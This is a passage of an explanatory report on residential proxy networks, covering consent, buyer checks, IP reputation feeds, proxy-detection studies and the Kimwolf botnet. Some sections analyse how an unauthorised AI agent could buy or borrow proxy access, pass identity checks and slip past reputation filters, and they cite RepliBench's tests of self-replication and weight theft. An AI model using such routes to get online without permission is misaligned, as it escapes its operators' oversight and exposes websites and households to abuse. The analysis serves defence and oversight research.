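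Outsiders cannot easily verify that a network contains only willing households. The payments also attract criminals, who can enrol other people's machines and collect the money. Silent Push believes this is why the operator of a bandwidth app it studied withdrew its SDK for developers, after criminals had used a botnet to install the software in bulk. Google said in January that claims of ethical sourcing need "transparent, auditable proof of user consent", as quoted by Layer3 Intel.

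Resale also makes consent harder to verify. Layer3 Intel examined a large seller that advertises its consent and customer checks, and found that 59% of its exit addresses also appeared on at least one competing network. Layer3 Intel takes this to mean that the seller buys addresses from outside suppliers and can't confirm that their owners consented. Some of the overlap could also come from households that run several proxy apps, so 59% isn't necessarily the share of addresses used without consent.

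Even people who consent directly may not understand what they are agreeing to. A survey by Corrons and Rubín found that few Americans understood residential proxies, and that 76.5% said they would be concerned about strangers' traffic on their home connection once they had read how it works. A network that relied on consent and explained itself properly would probably be much smaller and more expensive than today's networks.

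### Who checks the buyer?

Banks and other regulated firms have to verify their customers' identities, a duty known as "know your customer" or KYC. Some proxy sellers claim to do the same. Alarum said NetNut performed KYC checks, and DiviNetworks assured the internet providers it recruited that only verified corporations could be customers.

Spur disputes this. It reports that an individual could sign up, pay and send traffic without corporate verification or any meaningful check, and its research partners bought ordinary NetNut sessions for its tests. These purchases count against the claim that every buyer was a verified corporation, though NetNut may have looked more closely at some customers. According to Spur, resellers of the same addresses typically made no identity checks, while NetNut might at least assign an account manager.

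NetNut's resellers were less strict than NetNut, and Mi and colleagues' 2017 purchases had already shown the same pattern. A reseller has little reason to turn anyone away, because it earns money from each extra customer while complaints about abuse go to the household or perhaps to the company that runs the exit nodes. Lumen treats accepting only cryptocurrency from anonymous customers as one sign that a service is malicious. It quotes a small service that told customers, "We do not require registration and do not monitor your actions."

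### Could an AI agent be a customer?

To buy access, an agent would need a connection to the seller, some money and a way past any checks the seller makes. The connection depends on the sandbox's egress filter, and if the filter blocks the seller, the other two don't matter.

Money is less of an obstacle for an agent inside a company than for one that has to support itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent (2026)* explains that a self-supporting agent's expected income must at least cover its running costs, including computing power and storage. That is demanding for an agent on its own, but an agent inside a company doesn't have to do it because the company already pays those costs. It would need only enough money for the proxy. At the prices Silent Push found, a gigabyte costs less than $8 and is enough for several hundred ordinary web pages.

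An AI agent may find it harder to make a payment for proxy access than to afford it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that agents aren't legal persons, so they struggle to use banks and depend on cryptocurrency. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security problems in commerce by AI agents, says that the rules for identity checks assume a human account holder, so it's unclear who the customer is when an agent controls the account. Some proxy sellers now advertise to AI agents and accept payment without an account, which removes much of this difficulty.

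An agent might not need to buy proxy access itself. Many companies already pay for residential proxies to collect data, and an agent working on such a project may have legitimate access to the account. It could misuse the service even though its employer had obtained it lawfully and passed every check. The seller would see a known customer sending slightly more traffic than usual.

*RepliBench* (2025), a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures the abilities an agent would need to copy itself and keep running without permission, including the ability to acquire services. Its 86 tasks fall into 20 families, which cover obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copying the model to new computers and keeping it running there. In 15 of the 20 families, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better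 than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that was true in only 9 families. The models could rent computers from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass identity checks.

The last result is less reassuring for proxies than for cloud computing, because an agent doesn't need the skill that the models lacked if a reseller makes no identity checks. The models are from early 2025 and today's are far more capable, so the scores are better treated as a minimum for current models. The break-in at Hugging Face was technically much harder than signing up for a subscription, but it doesn't show that an agent could produce an identity document or sit through a video call.

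Success on simulated tasks also wouldn't show that an agent could buy access from a real seller. A simulated seller has no fraud team to notice odd behaviour, and a simulated payment can't be declined. Counting one success in ten attempts as a pass also ignores the records that nine failures would leave with the seller, the payment company and perhaps the agent's operator. *RepliBench* measures whether an agent can obtain a service when told to, not how often it would decide to do so against its operator's wishes.

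### Proposed remedies

Better identity checks would make anonymous purchases harder and provide a name to follow up after an incident. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes an equivalent for agents called "Know Your Agent". A firm would have to know who operates an agent, which legal person is responsible for it, which accounts it can spend from and up to what limit, and how to withdraw its authority. *SoK* suggests that whoever deploys an agent should prove their identity when deploying it and have that identity linked to the agent's digital identifier, while the platform operator monitors the agent's transactions.

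Both proposals are about finance, but a proxy seller could apply them. An account that an agent opened would then be traceable to a responsible company. Spending limits would help even if no seller cooperated, because the agent's own operator can set them. The checks would work only at sellers that adopt them, and an agent trying to hide can choose another seller, often one that uses many of the same homes.

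An identity check also can't detect an agent that uses its employer's account. To catch this, a seller would have to monitor the account's traffic and tell the customer about anything unusual. That is more monitoring than Lumen finds at the cheap end of the market, and customers who buy proxies for privacy may not want it.

Other proposals target the supply of home devices to proxy networks. IST calls app stores and retailers the key points of leverage. According to Krebs on Security, Amazon prohibits apps that provide proxy services to third parties, and Roku reportedly bars proxy SDKs and has removed apps that contained them. In the summer of 2026, Samsung followed LG in acting against such apps. These bans are attractive because a few companies can enforce them across millions of televisions, and households don't have to understand what a proxy is.

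Bans on apps don't affect the unofficial TV boxes that supplied much of Popa, because the boxes' proxy software doesn't come from the official app stores. Retailers would have to stop selling the boxes. The arrangement that Spur found at Howard University needed no app. IST also asks whether Europe's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, would make it easier or harder for app stores to act.

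Lumen wants regulation that protects device owners, and coordinated action against several networks at once. It urges phone and internet companies to block the servers that control botnets and to count the customer devices that contact those servers. Layer3 Intel's figures support coordination, since taking down NetNut alone left most of its addresses available elsewhere.

If such measures worked, they would spare many households and make home IP addresses more expensive. A company that scrapes millions of pages a day would notice the higher price immediately, but an agent that needs one gigabyte might still be able to afford ten times the price. For agents, checks on buyers and limits on the agents' spending therefore matter more than the size of the supply.

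## Why IP reputation misses home addresses in the GreyNoise study

If an AI agent gets a proxy account, its traffic reaches websites from a home IP address. To decide whether to let a visitor in, many websites check the visitor's address against a reputation feed, a regularly updated list of addresses recently used for abuse.

Feeds get their evidence from sensors, from people who report attacks, or from both. Quandt and Martins, in *How VPNs and Residential Proxies Are Used in Abuse*, describe how AbuseIPDB compiles its feed from users' reports. It checks these reports against honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attacks, and scores how far it trusts each reporter. GreyNoise relies on thousands of sensors of its own. In either case, an address gets a bad reputation in three steps:

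1. The address does something suspicious where a sensor or a potential reporter can see it, such as trying passwords on a decoy.
2. The feed's operator records this and lists the address once there is enough evidence.
3. Subscribers download the new list. They then block the address, limit how many requests it can make or challenge its visitors with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs.

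IP reputation works well against a rented server that keeps its address for months, because an address used in an attack yesterday will probably be used in another tomorrow. It works badly when a proxy customer's requests leave through a thousand different homes. Each home may account for a single failed login, which looks like a typing mistake, and by the time anyone flags the address, the customer is using another.

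Quandt and Martins, who work for IPinfo, measured how long exit nodes last. Most websites still rely on the older IPv4 addresses. About a third of the exit nodes with these addresses were active for only a day and another 43% for less than a week, with an average of 7.8 days. A reputation list published the next morning would be too late for the first group but could still catch many of the others. It would nearly always be too late for the newer IPv6 addresses, because almost 88% of them lasted one day.

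Snowflake, a volunteer network that relays traffic for people in censored countries, gives another indication of how fast a list of addresses goes out of date. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) found that a list of every relay observed so far covered about 80% of the relays active the next day and 65% of those active a week later. A reputation feed would be less complete, because it contains only the addresses that somebody caught misbehaving.

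Of more than 94 million residential proxy addresses known to IPinfo, just over 6% met the threshold that Quandt and Martins set for abuse in AbuseIPDB's data. A website that refused every address above that threshold would have admitted about 94% of the known exit nodes. Many of these may never have relayed an attack, so the feed wasn't necessarily wrong about them, but the website couldn't have learned from it that they were proxies. According to *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels*, most of the proxy addresses that Mi and colleagues collected in 2017 were also missing from known blocklists.

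### The household that gets the blame

Reputation feeds usually keep an address listed after the proxy customer has stopped using it. If a feed listed an average IPv4 exit node on the first day it relayed traffic and kept it there for 30 days, the address would stay listed for about three weeks after it had stopped relaying. In that time the address may pass to another household, which would then face CAPTCHAs and refused logins without knowing why. Shorter listings would spare more households but would also let more active exit nodes through.

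The harm is greater where many customers share an address. Giotsas and Fayed write in the Cloudflare post *One IP address, many users* that a single IPv4 address may now represent hundreds or even thousands of users. One infected TV box could make all of them look suspicious. Customers don't choose to share addresses and shouldn't suffer for it, according to slides from the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025). Sharing is heaviest where providers are short of IPv4 addresses, so blocking can also affect some socio-economic groups more than others.

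A website could instead use data sold by IPinfo to refuse every address that belongs to a proxy network, without waiting for an attack from it. But IPinfo saw more than 75 million exit nodes in a single month, and residents also use most of those connections. Quandt's *Why Am I Seeing So Many Residential Proxies Flagged in My Traffic?* describes a customer who found some sign of a residential proxy on close to 30% of its traffic, and few businesses could turn away that much.

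### What GreyNoise measured

The best-known figures on this problem come from a study GreyNoise (2026) announced in April. From 29 November 2025 to 27 February 2026, its sensors in more than 80 countries recorded 4.02 billion sessions from 5.72 million IP addresses. A session is roughly one exchange between an outside machine and a sensor. GreyNoise excluded known harmless scanners and traffic whose source address could have been forged.

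Home connections made up 39% of the addresses but only 22% of the sessions. GreyNoise reports that each residential address averaged fewer than three sessions, with a median of one, and that its sensors recorded 78% of these addresses at most twice. Help Net Security reported that the home traffic came from 683 internet providers, none of which accounted for more than 8% of it, so blocking a few providers wouldn't have helped much either.

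The 78% is the share of residential addresses that GreyNoise saw at most twice. Residential addresses were 39% of all addresses, so those seen at most twice were about 30% of the total. Fixed Intel's *Residential proxies evaded IP reputation checks in 78% of 4B sessions*, a copy of an article from the security news site BleepingComputer, overstates this finding by applying the 78% to sessions in its headline.

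If the published totals are right, about 1.74 million such addresses produced at most two sessions each. That is no more than 3.5 million sessions, or less than 0.1% of the 4.02 billion total.

"Evaded" is also too strong. In its press release, GreyNoise infers that these addresses are invisible to reputation feeds from how rarely its own sensors saw them. A direct test would be to look up each address in several feeds at the moment it made contact.

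### Figures that do not fit together

GreyNoise's average of fewer than three sessions per address can't be right for the full dataset. By its own percentages, about 884 million sessions came from about 2.23 million residential addresses, an average of nearly 400 per address. A few extremely busy addresses could explain a median of one alongside an average of nearly 400, but not an average below three, because the average is the total number of sessions divided by the number of addresses.

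The most likely explanation is that some of the figures describe a small sample. GreyNoise's introductory page for the full report, *The Invisible Army*, lists a "30,000-session validated sample" whose addresses the company classified using IPinfo's data. If 22% of those sessions were residential, there were 6,600 of them. The announcement of a webinar on the study, GreyNoise's *The Invisible Army* (2026), mentions a group of 2,487 IP addresses. Dividing 6,600 by 2,487 gives 2.7 sessions per address, which is indeed just under three.

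Another pair of numbers supports this reading. GreyNoise found 33 residential addresses probing company VPN login pages, and the BleepingComputer article says 1.3% of residential addresses did so, which matches 33 out of 2,487.

| | Full dataset | Probable sample |
|---|---|---|
| Residential sessions | 884 million | 6,600 |
| Residential addresses | 2.23 million | 2,487 |
| Average sessions per residential address | 396 | 2.7 |

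The right-hand column is a reconstruction, and GreyNoise's own wording is evidence against it. In its summary of the study, GreyNoise says the 78% were seen at most twice "across the entire Global Observation Grid", its name for the whole sensor network. Neither the press release nor the summary reconciles that statement with the totals, so the published figures are inconsistent.

The claim that home addresses quickly vanish depends heavily on how GreyNoise drew its sample. The sample's 30,000 sessions are about one in every 134,000 that the company recorded. If they were drawn at random, an address that had contacted the sensors a thousand times would most likely not appear in the sample, and an address that appeared once might have been active all winter. In that case the 78% would mostly reflect the size of the sample.

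Even a count across the full network wouldn't prove that an address had stopped sending malicious traffic. In explaining how it decides where to put sensors, GreyNoise treats a large number of addresses seen only once as a warning that it's missing activity elsewhere. BleepingComputer reports that 89.7% of the residential addresses were active for less than a month. That could mean an hour or three weeks, and three weeks would give a reputation feed plenty of time to list an address.

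Quandt and Martins' work is therefore better evidence than the GreyNoise study for the claim that feeds miss most residential proxies, because they started with addresses they already believed to be exit nodes and checked how many had a record of abuse. However, IPinfo has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a way to identify proxies that have no such record.

### Who was behind the home addresses?

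GreyNoise's sensors mostly recorded scanning and probing, and the company says it cannot confirm that anyone broke into a working system. Code meant to exploit a weakness appeared in 0.1% of residential sessions, compared with 1.0% of sessions from hosting companies. GreyNoise interprets this as attackers using home connections to find targets and data centres to attack them, but the percentages would look the same if unrelated groups were doing the scanning and the attacking.

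Many of the home machines may not have been proxies. GreyNoise defines a residential proxy as a compromised home connection, which excludes people who knowingly share their bandwidth and includes infected computers that nobody rents out. The company attributes much of the traffic from India to home PCs infected with worms, programs that copy themselves between machines. It also found a separate group of routers and cameras that belonged to botnets and shared no addresses with the PCs. An infected PC that scans for new victims has no proxy customer who could switch to another home's connection, so if it appears under a new address, its internet provider probably assigned one.

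As evidence for the worm explanation, GreyNoise says India's traffic fell 34% at night, when people turn their computers off. However, the hourly figures in the webinar announcement, a peak of 11,503 sessions and a trough of 4,909, imply a fall of 57%. A fall of either size is consistent with home PCs, but it can't show whether someone was renting them out.

Infected devices and rented proxies overlap. For Quandt and Martins' study, AbuseIPDB bought access to two botnets and collected about 17,000 of their addresses. IPinfo had identified 41% of these as residential proxies. Treating every infected home as a proxy would have been wrong for most of these addresses, unless IPinfo had missed many proxies.

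GreyNoise checked its residential labels against data from Censys, a company that scans the internet and catalogues what is connected to it. The check confirmed 42% of the addresses as residential, or 62% if compromised home equipment is included. The other 38% were servers or scanners mislabelled as homes. If labels were wrong as often throughout the dataset, homes would account for about 24% of the addresses instead of 39%.

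GreyNoise recommends that defenders look at traffic behavior and device fingerprints (technical traits that stay the same when an address changes). This advice suits its threat detection business, but the company also sells blocklists, which gives it some reason not to call IP reputation "structurally broken".

### Refusing agents and recognising them

GreyNoise's sensors would rarely encounter an AI agent that used a proxy to visit particular websites. They are designed to catch machines that scan the internet indiscriminately, while an agent looking for the answers to a test, for example, would go straight to the site that has them. The visit would not affect the reputation of the proxy's IP address unless the site's owner noticed and reported it.

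For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents, AI systems that operate a browser, to test websites in January and February 2026 and looked up the agents' addresses with a commercial reputation service. All of ChatGPT Agent's visits came from one network, and the service classed 88% of the agent's addresses as hosting and 14% as abusive. Two other cloud-based agents arrived through US residential proxies, which their makers advertise as a feature. Each used addresses from about 35 networks, and the service classed no more than 2% of those addresses as hosting or as abusive.

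One of those two agents also has a "stealth" mode, which sent its traffic through different addresses, and the service flagged 98% of those addresses on both counts. The reputation evidently depended on the route, since the same agent looked like a household on one route and like an abusive server on the other.

An agent that runs on its user's own computer doesn't need a proxy to pass an IP reputation check. The service flagged none of the addresses of agents that ran on the researchers' machines, which used a university's network. Cloudflare's free bot filter also let through simple scrapers from that network, although they identified themselves as automated. Fayolle and colleagues found that the filter blocked only traffic from known data centres, and they believe the university's good reputation protected the scrapers.

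Challenging suspicious visitors instead of blocking them does less harm to households, but it is a weak barrier to agents. Two of the six agents in the study passed every defence, including the CAPTCHAs. The researchers could still distinguish all six from human visitors by technical details of their browsers and connections, though all the human visits came from two computers.

A listed address is therefore a reason for caution, though the current visitor may be innocent. A website learns very little from an unlisted home address, because the visitor could be a person, an agent on that person's laptop or an agent in a distant data centre. A service that wants to limit what agents do would do better to attach the limits to something harder to replace than an address, such as a verified account.

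IP addresses are more useful for recognising agents whose operators want them to be recognised. If a company runs its agents or crawlers from fixed addresses and publishes those addresses, a website can check whether a visitor using the company's name is genuine. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* describes scanners that pretend to be AI companies' crawlers while they look for files that leak passwords. This check would expose such scanners, but not a misaligned agent that came through a residential proxy and presented itself as an ordinary browser, because the agent would not claim to belong to a company whose addresses the website could check.

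## Experiments in detecting proxied traffic

Reputation feeds rate a home IP address by its past activity, but relaying also changes how a connection behaves while it is in use. Researchers have looked for these changes at the website that receives a request and on the home network that relays it, and have searched phone apps for proxy code. A correct detection by any of these methods shows that a proxy service is involved, but not whether the customer is a price-monitoring company, a fraudster or an AI agent, because the exit node relays all their requests in the same way.

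### Delays that a website can measure

A website can detect a relay by comparing how long the relay and the visitor's browser take to reply. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person in India who visits a US website through a relay in Canada. The website's server first sends a signal that the relay answers, and the reply arrives after 35 milliseconds. It then sends a signal that only the browser can answer, and the reply takes 250 milliseconds because the signal has to travel to Canada, on to India and back. On a direct visit the two times would be about the same, so the 215-millisecond difference reveals the relay even if its address has a clean record.

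With residential proxies, a website can often find this difference without sending any extra signals. An encrypted connection begins with a TCP handshake, which opens the connection, followed by a TLS handshake, which sets up the encryption. The exit node completes the TCP handshake itself, but the customer's software has to complete the TLS handshake.

In *BADPASS* (2022), Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues used this difference to detect web-scraping bots. They tested the method on requests from their own machines, so they knew each request's true origin. *Inside Residential IP Proxies* (2023), by Chiapponi, Dacier and Thonnard, describes the set-up. Twenty-two machines in 11 locations, from Brazil to Japan, acted as both customers and websites, requesting pages from one another through four proxy services. Each request's web address encoded the sending machine and the proxy service. The machines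 sent 69.9 million requests in 110 days.

The team concluded that a website can tell in practice whether a request comes directly from a device or is relayed through another. The conditions probably favoured detection, because the team let the services choose exit nodes anywhere in the world, so many detours must have been long.

The 2023 paper also describes a test in which a server received connection requests but never answered them. An ordinary computer repeats its request for a while and then gives up. The proxy services instead tried again from other homes, on average three to four per request and mostly in different countries, apparently in case the first home was at fault. Two of the three services in this test also repeated their attempts in a distinctive pattern, which would let a website recognise them from a single request. But to see the pattern, the website would have to keep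 visitors waiting, so the test is better suited to visitors who already look suspicious.

Ramesh and colleagues published error rates for timing detection. They built their tool for companies that pay people to view advertisements, because some users pretend to be in a country that pays more. The tool sends 100 signals to the visitor's browser and compares the fastest response time with that of the visitor's public IP address. It flags the visitor if the difference is above 50 milliseconds. The team tested the tool on its own machines and on volunteers recruited through Twitter, who contributed 283 measurements from 37 countries.

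The tool flagged 2 of 210 supposedly direct visits as relayed. One of these flags was probably correct, because the volunteer seems to have forgotten that Apple's built-in relay was on. The tool also missed 136 of 964 relayed visits, or 14.1%. Ramesh and colleagues report a miss rate of 2.9% after excluding relays within 650 miles of the user, VPN servers that weren't where their sellers claimed, and mislabelled measurements. That rate is fair for their purpose, which is to catch people who fake a distant location. A website that wants to detect every relay should expect a rate closer to 14.1%, or higher. The tool missed 36% of relayed visits among the volunteers, who often used a VPN server near home.

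Most of these relays were commercial VPN servers, and home connections are harder to measure. About 94% of the VPN addresses answered a direct signal, but only 56% of the direct visitors' connections did, and an exit node's connection is more like a direct visitor's. When an address doesn't answer, the TCP handshake can provide a measurement instead, but only one per connection, and brief congestion can distort it. Ramesh and colleagues cite earlier research in which a fifth of internet users had extra delays of more than about 80 milliseconds, well above their own threshold, at least 5% of the time.

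The most recent test, *Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026), used actual home-proxy software. The researchers ran a large proxy service's bandwidth-sharing app on simulated Android phones and recorded the traffic at intervals between April 2024 and July 2025. A script browsed popular websites on the same phones to provide ordinary connections for comparison. To represent what a website would see, the researchers took relayed and direct connections to 100 sites and trained a classifier mainly on the timing and size of the first 20 packets. It caught 98% of 328 relayed connections and wrongly flagged 0.2% of 2,000 direct ones.

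These are excellent results, but 0.2% of 2,000 is only four connections, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. Ali and colleagues also recorded the packets at the phones instead of at the websites, and all the direct visits came from their own script. Real visitors use crowded mobile networks and satellite links, which can cause delays that a script on one network doesn't encounter.

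### Traffic patterns on the exit node's network

A home's internet provider can see both sides of the relay, and so can a company if somebody's phone acts as an exit node on its office network. To find out what these observers could learn from the traffic, Huang and colleagues joined three proxy services as volunteers. The services rejected their rented cloud computers, so they used servers on a US university's network, which all three services accepted, and machines in China with home-type IP addresses, which two accepted. From June to December 2022, they recorded 116 million flows, where a flow is all the packets of one connection.

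The team also bought access to two of the services and sent 58 million test requests through them. Each of the team's own machines relayed some of these requests, 2,584 in total, which confirmed that the machines were exit nodes. The third service rejected the researchers as customers after a strict background check.

The recordings show that an exit node can relay abuse without its owner noticing. Much of the traffic went to shops, social media and search engines, but the machines also relayed about 549,000 spam emails, of which some 104,000 were delivered. The machines in China relayed visits to 73 sensitive systems there, including control pages for power plants, water systems and airports. Huang and colleagues discovered the abuse only when they analysed the recordings afterwards, too late to block it.

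Relayed traffic was easy to separate from the rest for these three services. Connections to the gateways used recognisable server names or an unusual form of encryption, and the remaining traffic was to websites. But signatures like these don't work for a service that nobody has studied, so the team also trained general classifiers to recognise either relayed flows or tunnel flows, which run between the exit node and the gateway. The training and test data contained 6,000 flows of each kind, plus 5,000 ordinary flows from two public research collections.

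One type of classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. It used packet sizes, the gaps between packets and the balance of uploads and downloads, all of which can be measured without reading the packets' contents. The balance is especially useful for identifying tunnel flows, because an exit node uploads to the gateway whatever it downloads from a website. The other type was a transformer, a kind of neural network, which used the first five packets of each flow.

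| Target | Classifier | Packets examined | Share caught | Other flows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relayed flows | Random forest | First 64 | 88.8% | 1.9% |
| Relayed flows | Transformer | First 5 | 93.0% | 4.0% |
| Tunnel flows | Random forest | First 64 | 91.4% | 2.2% |
| Tunnel flows | Transformer | First 5 | 88.9% | 5.4% |

A random forest that examined only the first four outgoing packets found tunnel flows almost as well, so a network could cut off many of these connections soon after they opened. According to Ali and colleagues, the first few packets of a relayed flow are so informative because they include both handshakes. The classifier therefore indirectly measures the same delay that a website can.

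The rates of wrongly flagged flows are hard to apply to a real household. In the tests of detecting relayed flows, more than half of the "other" flows were tunnel flows, which a household without an exit node would not produce. The ordinary flows came from other researchers' networks, recorded years apart. A classifier could have partly learned to distinguish those networks from the team's own machines, which is easier than distinguishing proxied from ordinary traffic on one network. Ali and colleagues make a similar criticism.

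Huang and colleagues expected their classifiers to work for other services too, but all three services appeared in both the training and the test data. A stricter test would leave one service out of training and then try to detect it. Ali and colleagues came closest to this when they applied the strongest of the random forests to the service they had recorded, which wasn't one of the original three. It detected 99% of the relayed connections. If they first retrained it on that service's traffic, the result shows that the same features are useful for a fourth service, but not that a trained classifier can detect a service absent from its training data.

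Ali and colleagues' own method for internet providers has two steps. The first finds homes with an exit node by detecting the node's connections to the gateway, most of which stayed open for about ten minutes and uploaded a lot of data. Their classifier caught 98% of these connections and wrongly flagged 0.01% of all others.

The second step is to decide which of the home's other connections are relayed. Relayed data enters and leaves the home at nearly the same time, so a burst on a connection to a website should coincide with a burst on the connection to the gateway. The researchers' simpler method compares how much data the two connections carry in each tenth of a second. Their best model, a transformer that uses the first 50 packets of both connections, detected 99.6% of relayed connections and wrongly flagged 0.01% of the household's own.

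These rates are more informative than the earlier ones because the ordinary and proxied traffic came from the same phones at the same time. However, the browsing was still scripted, and the data covers one service in one location. Ali and colleagues expect the models to need regular retraining as traffic changes. They also found that classifiers relying mainly on timing are fragile if a proxy company disguises its traffic.

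### Proxy code inside Android apps

An app store or a security company can look for proxy software before it relays any traffic. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* tests whether an app's code reveals which proxy network it belongs to. The researchers assembled 3,781 apps from eight networks, including IPIDEA and Popa. Many came from an earlier collection of apps that had contacted proxy companies' servers.

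The researchers found further candidates by searching for apps that shared a code file with one already in the collection. Of the 1,736 apps found this way, they dropped the 675 that contained no sign of the proxy network in question and shared only a common library, such as one for showing advertisements. If those apps had been kept, the classifier would have learned to treat ordinary advertising code as evidence of a proxy.

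The method examines an app without running it:

1. Software takes the app apart and draws two graphs. One shows which of the app's functions call which others, and the other shows the branches inside each function.
2. Each point in a graph gets a label that describes it. In two further rounds, each point gets a new label that combines its own with those of its neighbours, so the labels come to describe small pieces of the app's structure.
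3. The software turns the labels from all rounds into a list of 2,048 numbers, and a classifier compares this list with those of known proxy apps.

The researchers scored the classifier with macro-F1, which is averaged over the eight networks and has a maximum of 1. For each network, it combines the share of the network's apps that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's attributions to that network that are correct. The classifier scored 0.950 when the researchers kept apps that shared a code file in the same set, either training or testing. The score fell to 0.722 when they also kept different versions of the same app together. They consider the lower figure more realistic for apps from developers not represented in the training data.

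The graphs contributed little. A much older method that only lists features of the code, such as the system functions an app calls, scored 0.951 and 0.786 on the same two tests. An app's contents evidently matter more than how its parts are connected.

Networks missing from the training data are a greater problem. The researchers trained a detector on seven networks at a time and tested it on the eighth, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of other apps. It found 42% of IPIDEA's apps and 9% of Popa's. For the two networks with the most apps in the collection, it found 7% and 0.5%. A company relying on such a detector before anyone identified Popa would therefore have missed most Popa apps.

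In another test, the researchers applied the classifier to 4,887 apps drawn at random from Google Play, none of which contained a known sign of proxy software. With a threshold that kept 95% of the known proxy apps, it assigned 5.2% of the Google Play apps to a proxy network. A few may have contained proxy code that the researchers' scan had missed, but most were probably false alarms.

A search of developers' other apps shows how such errors arise. The researchers picked 23 developers who had each published at least two apps that the classifier still assigned to a proxy network, and ran it on their other apps. It flagged 197, but only 26 contained known signs of the expected network's SDK. Of the other 171, 169 came from a single publisher that builds its apps from a template. The classifier had learned the template from older apps that contained an SDK, and then flagged apps that shared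 the template but had no SDK. Excluding this publisher, 26 of the 28 flagged apps contained signs of the expected SDK.

By contrast, a tool that matches known SDK code directly never named the wrong network on a sample of the proxy apps, but it found a match in only 52% of them. An app store could reasonably remove apps based on such a match and use the classifier only to choose which other apps an analyst should examine.

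### How many alarms would be correct?

How often a detector's alarms are right depends on both its error rates and how common proxies are in the traffic it examines. For example, if a hypothetical website receives a million connections, 1% of them through residential proxies, a detector that catches 95% of the proxied connections and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would raise 9,500 correct alarms and 19,800 false ones.

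| | Connections | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxied | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Direct | 990,000 | 19,800 | 970,200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 29,300 | 970,700 |

Only 9,500 of the 29,300 alarms are correct, or 32%. The detector is wrong about a small share of direct connections, but there are 99 times as many of those as proxied ones. In general, if a share *p* of connections is proxied, and the detector catches a share *c* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of correct alarms is

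*cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If 30% of the connections were proxied instead of 1%, the same detector's alarms would be right about 95% of the time.

Ali and colleagues measured this effect in their test of detection from the website's side. They kept the same 2,000 direct connections, which produced the same four false alarms, and reduced the number of proxied connections. With 100 proxied connections, 96% of the alarms were correct. With 10, the classifier still caught every proxied connection, but only 71% of its alarms were correct.

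The formula also allows a rough comparison of the published detectors. The last column below is based on the assumptions that 1% of whatever each detector examines is proxied and, optimistically, that its error rates would hold outside the experiment.

| Detector | Share caught | Wrongly flagged | Correct alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues, website | 85.9% | 0.95% | 48% |
| Ali and colleagues, website | 98.2% | 0.2% | 83% |
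| Huang and colleagues, relayed flows, random forest | 88.8% | 1.9% | 32% |
| Ali and colleagues, relayed flows, best model | 99.6% | 0.01% | 99% |
| *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels*, apps | 95% | 5.2% | 16% |

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Even if Huang and colleagues' random forest missed nothing, about two in three of its alarms would still be false. For apps, a prevalence of 1% is probably too high. If one app in a thousand were a proxy app, the researchers calculate that only 1.8% of the classifier's attributions would be correct.

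An internet provider can improve these odds by waiting for several alarms from the same home. The phones in Ali and colleagues' study opened about 200 gateway connections in a typical two-hour recording, so a real exit node would soon produce many alarms. The researchers suggest requiring a minimum number of alarms. This works less well if a household's own software repeatedly triggers the same false alarm. A website may not get repeated alarms, because a proxy customer may use each home only once.

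The harm from a false alarm depends on how the website responds. If 19,800 visitors are wrongly flagged, an extra login check is a small nuisance, but a block would keep them all out. Websites also need to handle correct alarms carefully, because many people use relays for privacy. Ramesh and colleagues advise websites to treat timing as one signal among several, not as proof of abuse.

AI agents would be much harder to find than proxied connections in general. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 proxied connections in the invented example came from agents that had no permission to be online. The detector would probably catch nine or ten of them, but it would raise 29,300 alarms in total, so only about one in 3,000 alarms would come from such an agent. Timing would not distinguish the agents from the other proxied connections, so an investigator would need other evidence, such as the proxy seller's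 account records or the logs of the company that runs the agents.

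## What organisations' own logs showed about Kimwolf

Classifiers for proxy traffic need packet recordings, which few organisations keep. Many do keep logs of the domain names their machines look up. In January 2026 Infoblox, a company that handles these lookups for large organisations, found that its customers' logs had contained traces of a botnet called Kimwolf for months.

Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices by 2 January, when *The Kimwolf Botnet is Stalking Your Local Network* (Krebs on Security, 2026) described how it spread. About two thirds of the devices were Android TV boxes with no security built in. The operators sold access to the devices' home connections and used the devices to force websites offline by flooding them with traffic.

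The botnet grew through poorly secured residential proxy services. A proxy customer should reach only the public internet through an exit node, but many services also let customers reach other devices on the exit node's local network. Kimwolf's operators used this access to infect unprotected devices that a router would normally shield from outsiders.

In mid-December, Ben Brundage of Synthient warned 11 proxy providers, many of them IPIDEA resellers. According to Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, IPIDEA was the main route for the infections and fixed the weakness on 28 December. IPIDEA blamed an old module meant for testing. Other sellers had the same weakness. *Beyond Kimwolf* (Sean S., 2026) reports that nearly every service Spur tested allowed access to the local network by default.

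In March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf and three similar botnets, which together had infected over three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man in May on suspicion of running Kimwolf, and he faces charges in Canada and the United States, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. Synthient's *Who Are The Victims of Residential Proxies?* names three newer botnets whose operators had already copied Kimwolf's method, although attempts to use it were slowly declining as fewer unprotected devices remained.

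### What a name-lookup log records

To connect to a website by name, a program first needs the site's IP address. It sends the name to a server called a resolver, which looks up the address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The resolver can log each request, typically with the time, the name, the answer and the IP address that the request came from.

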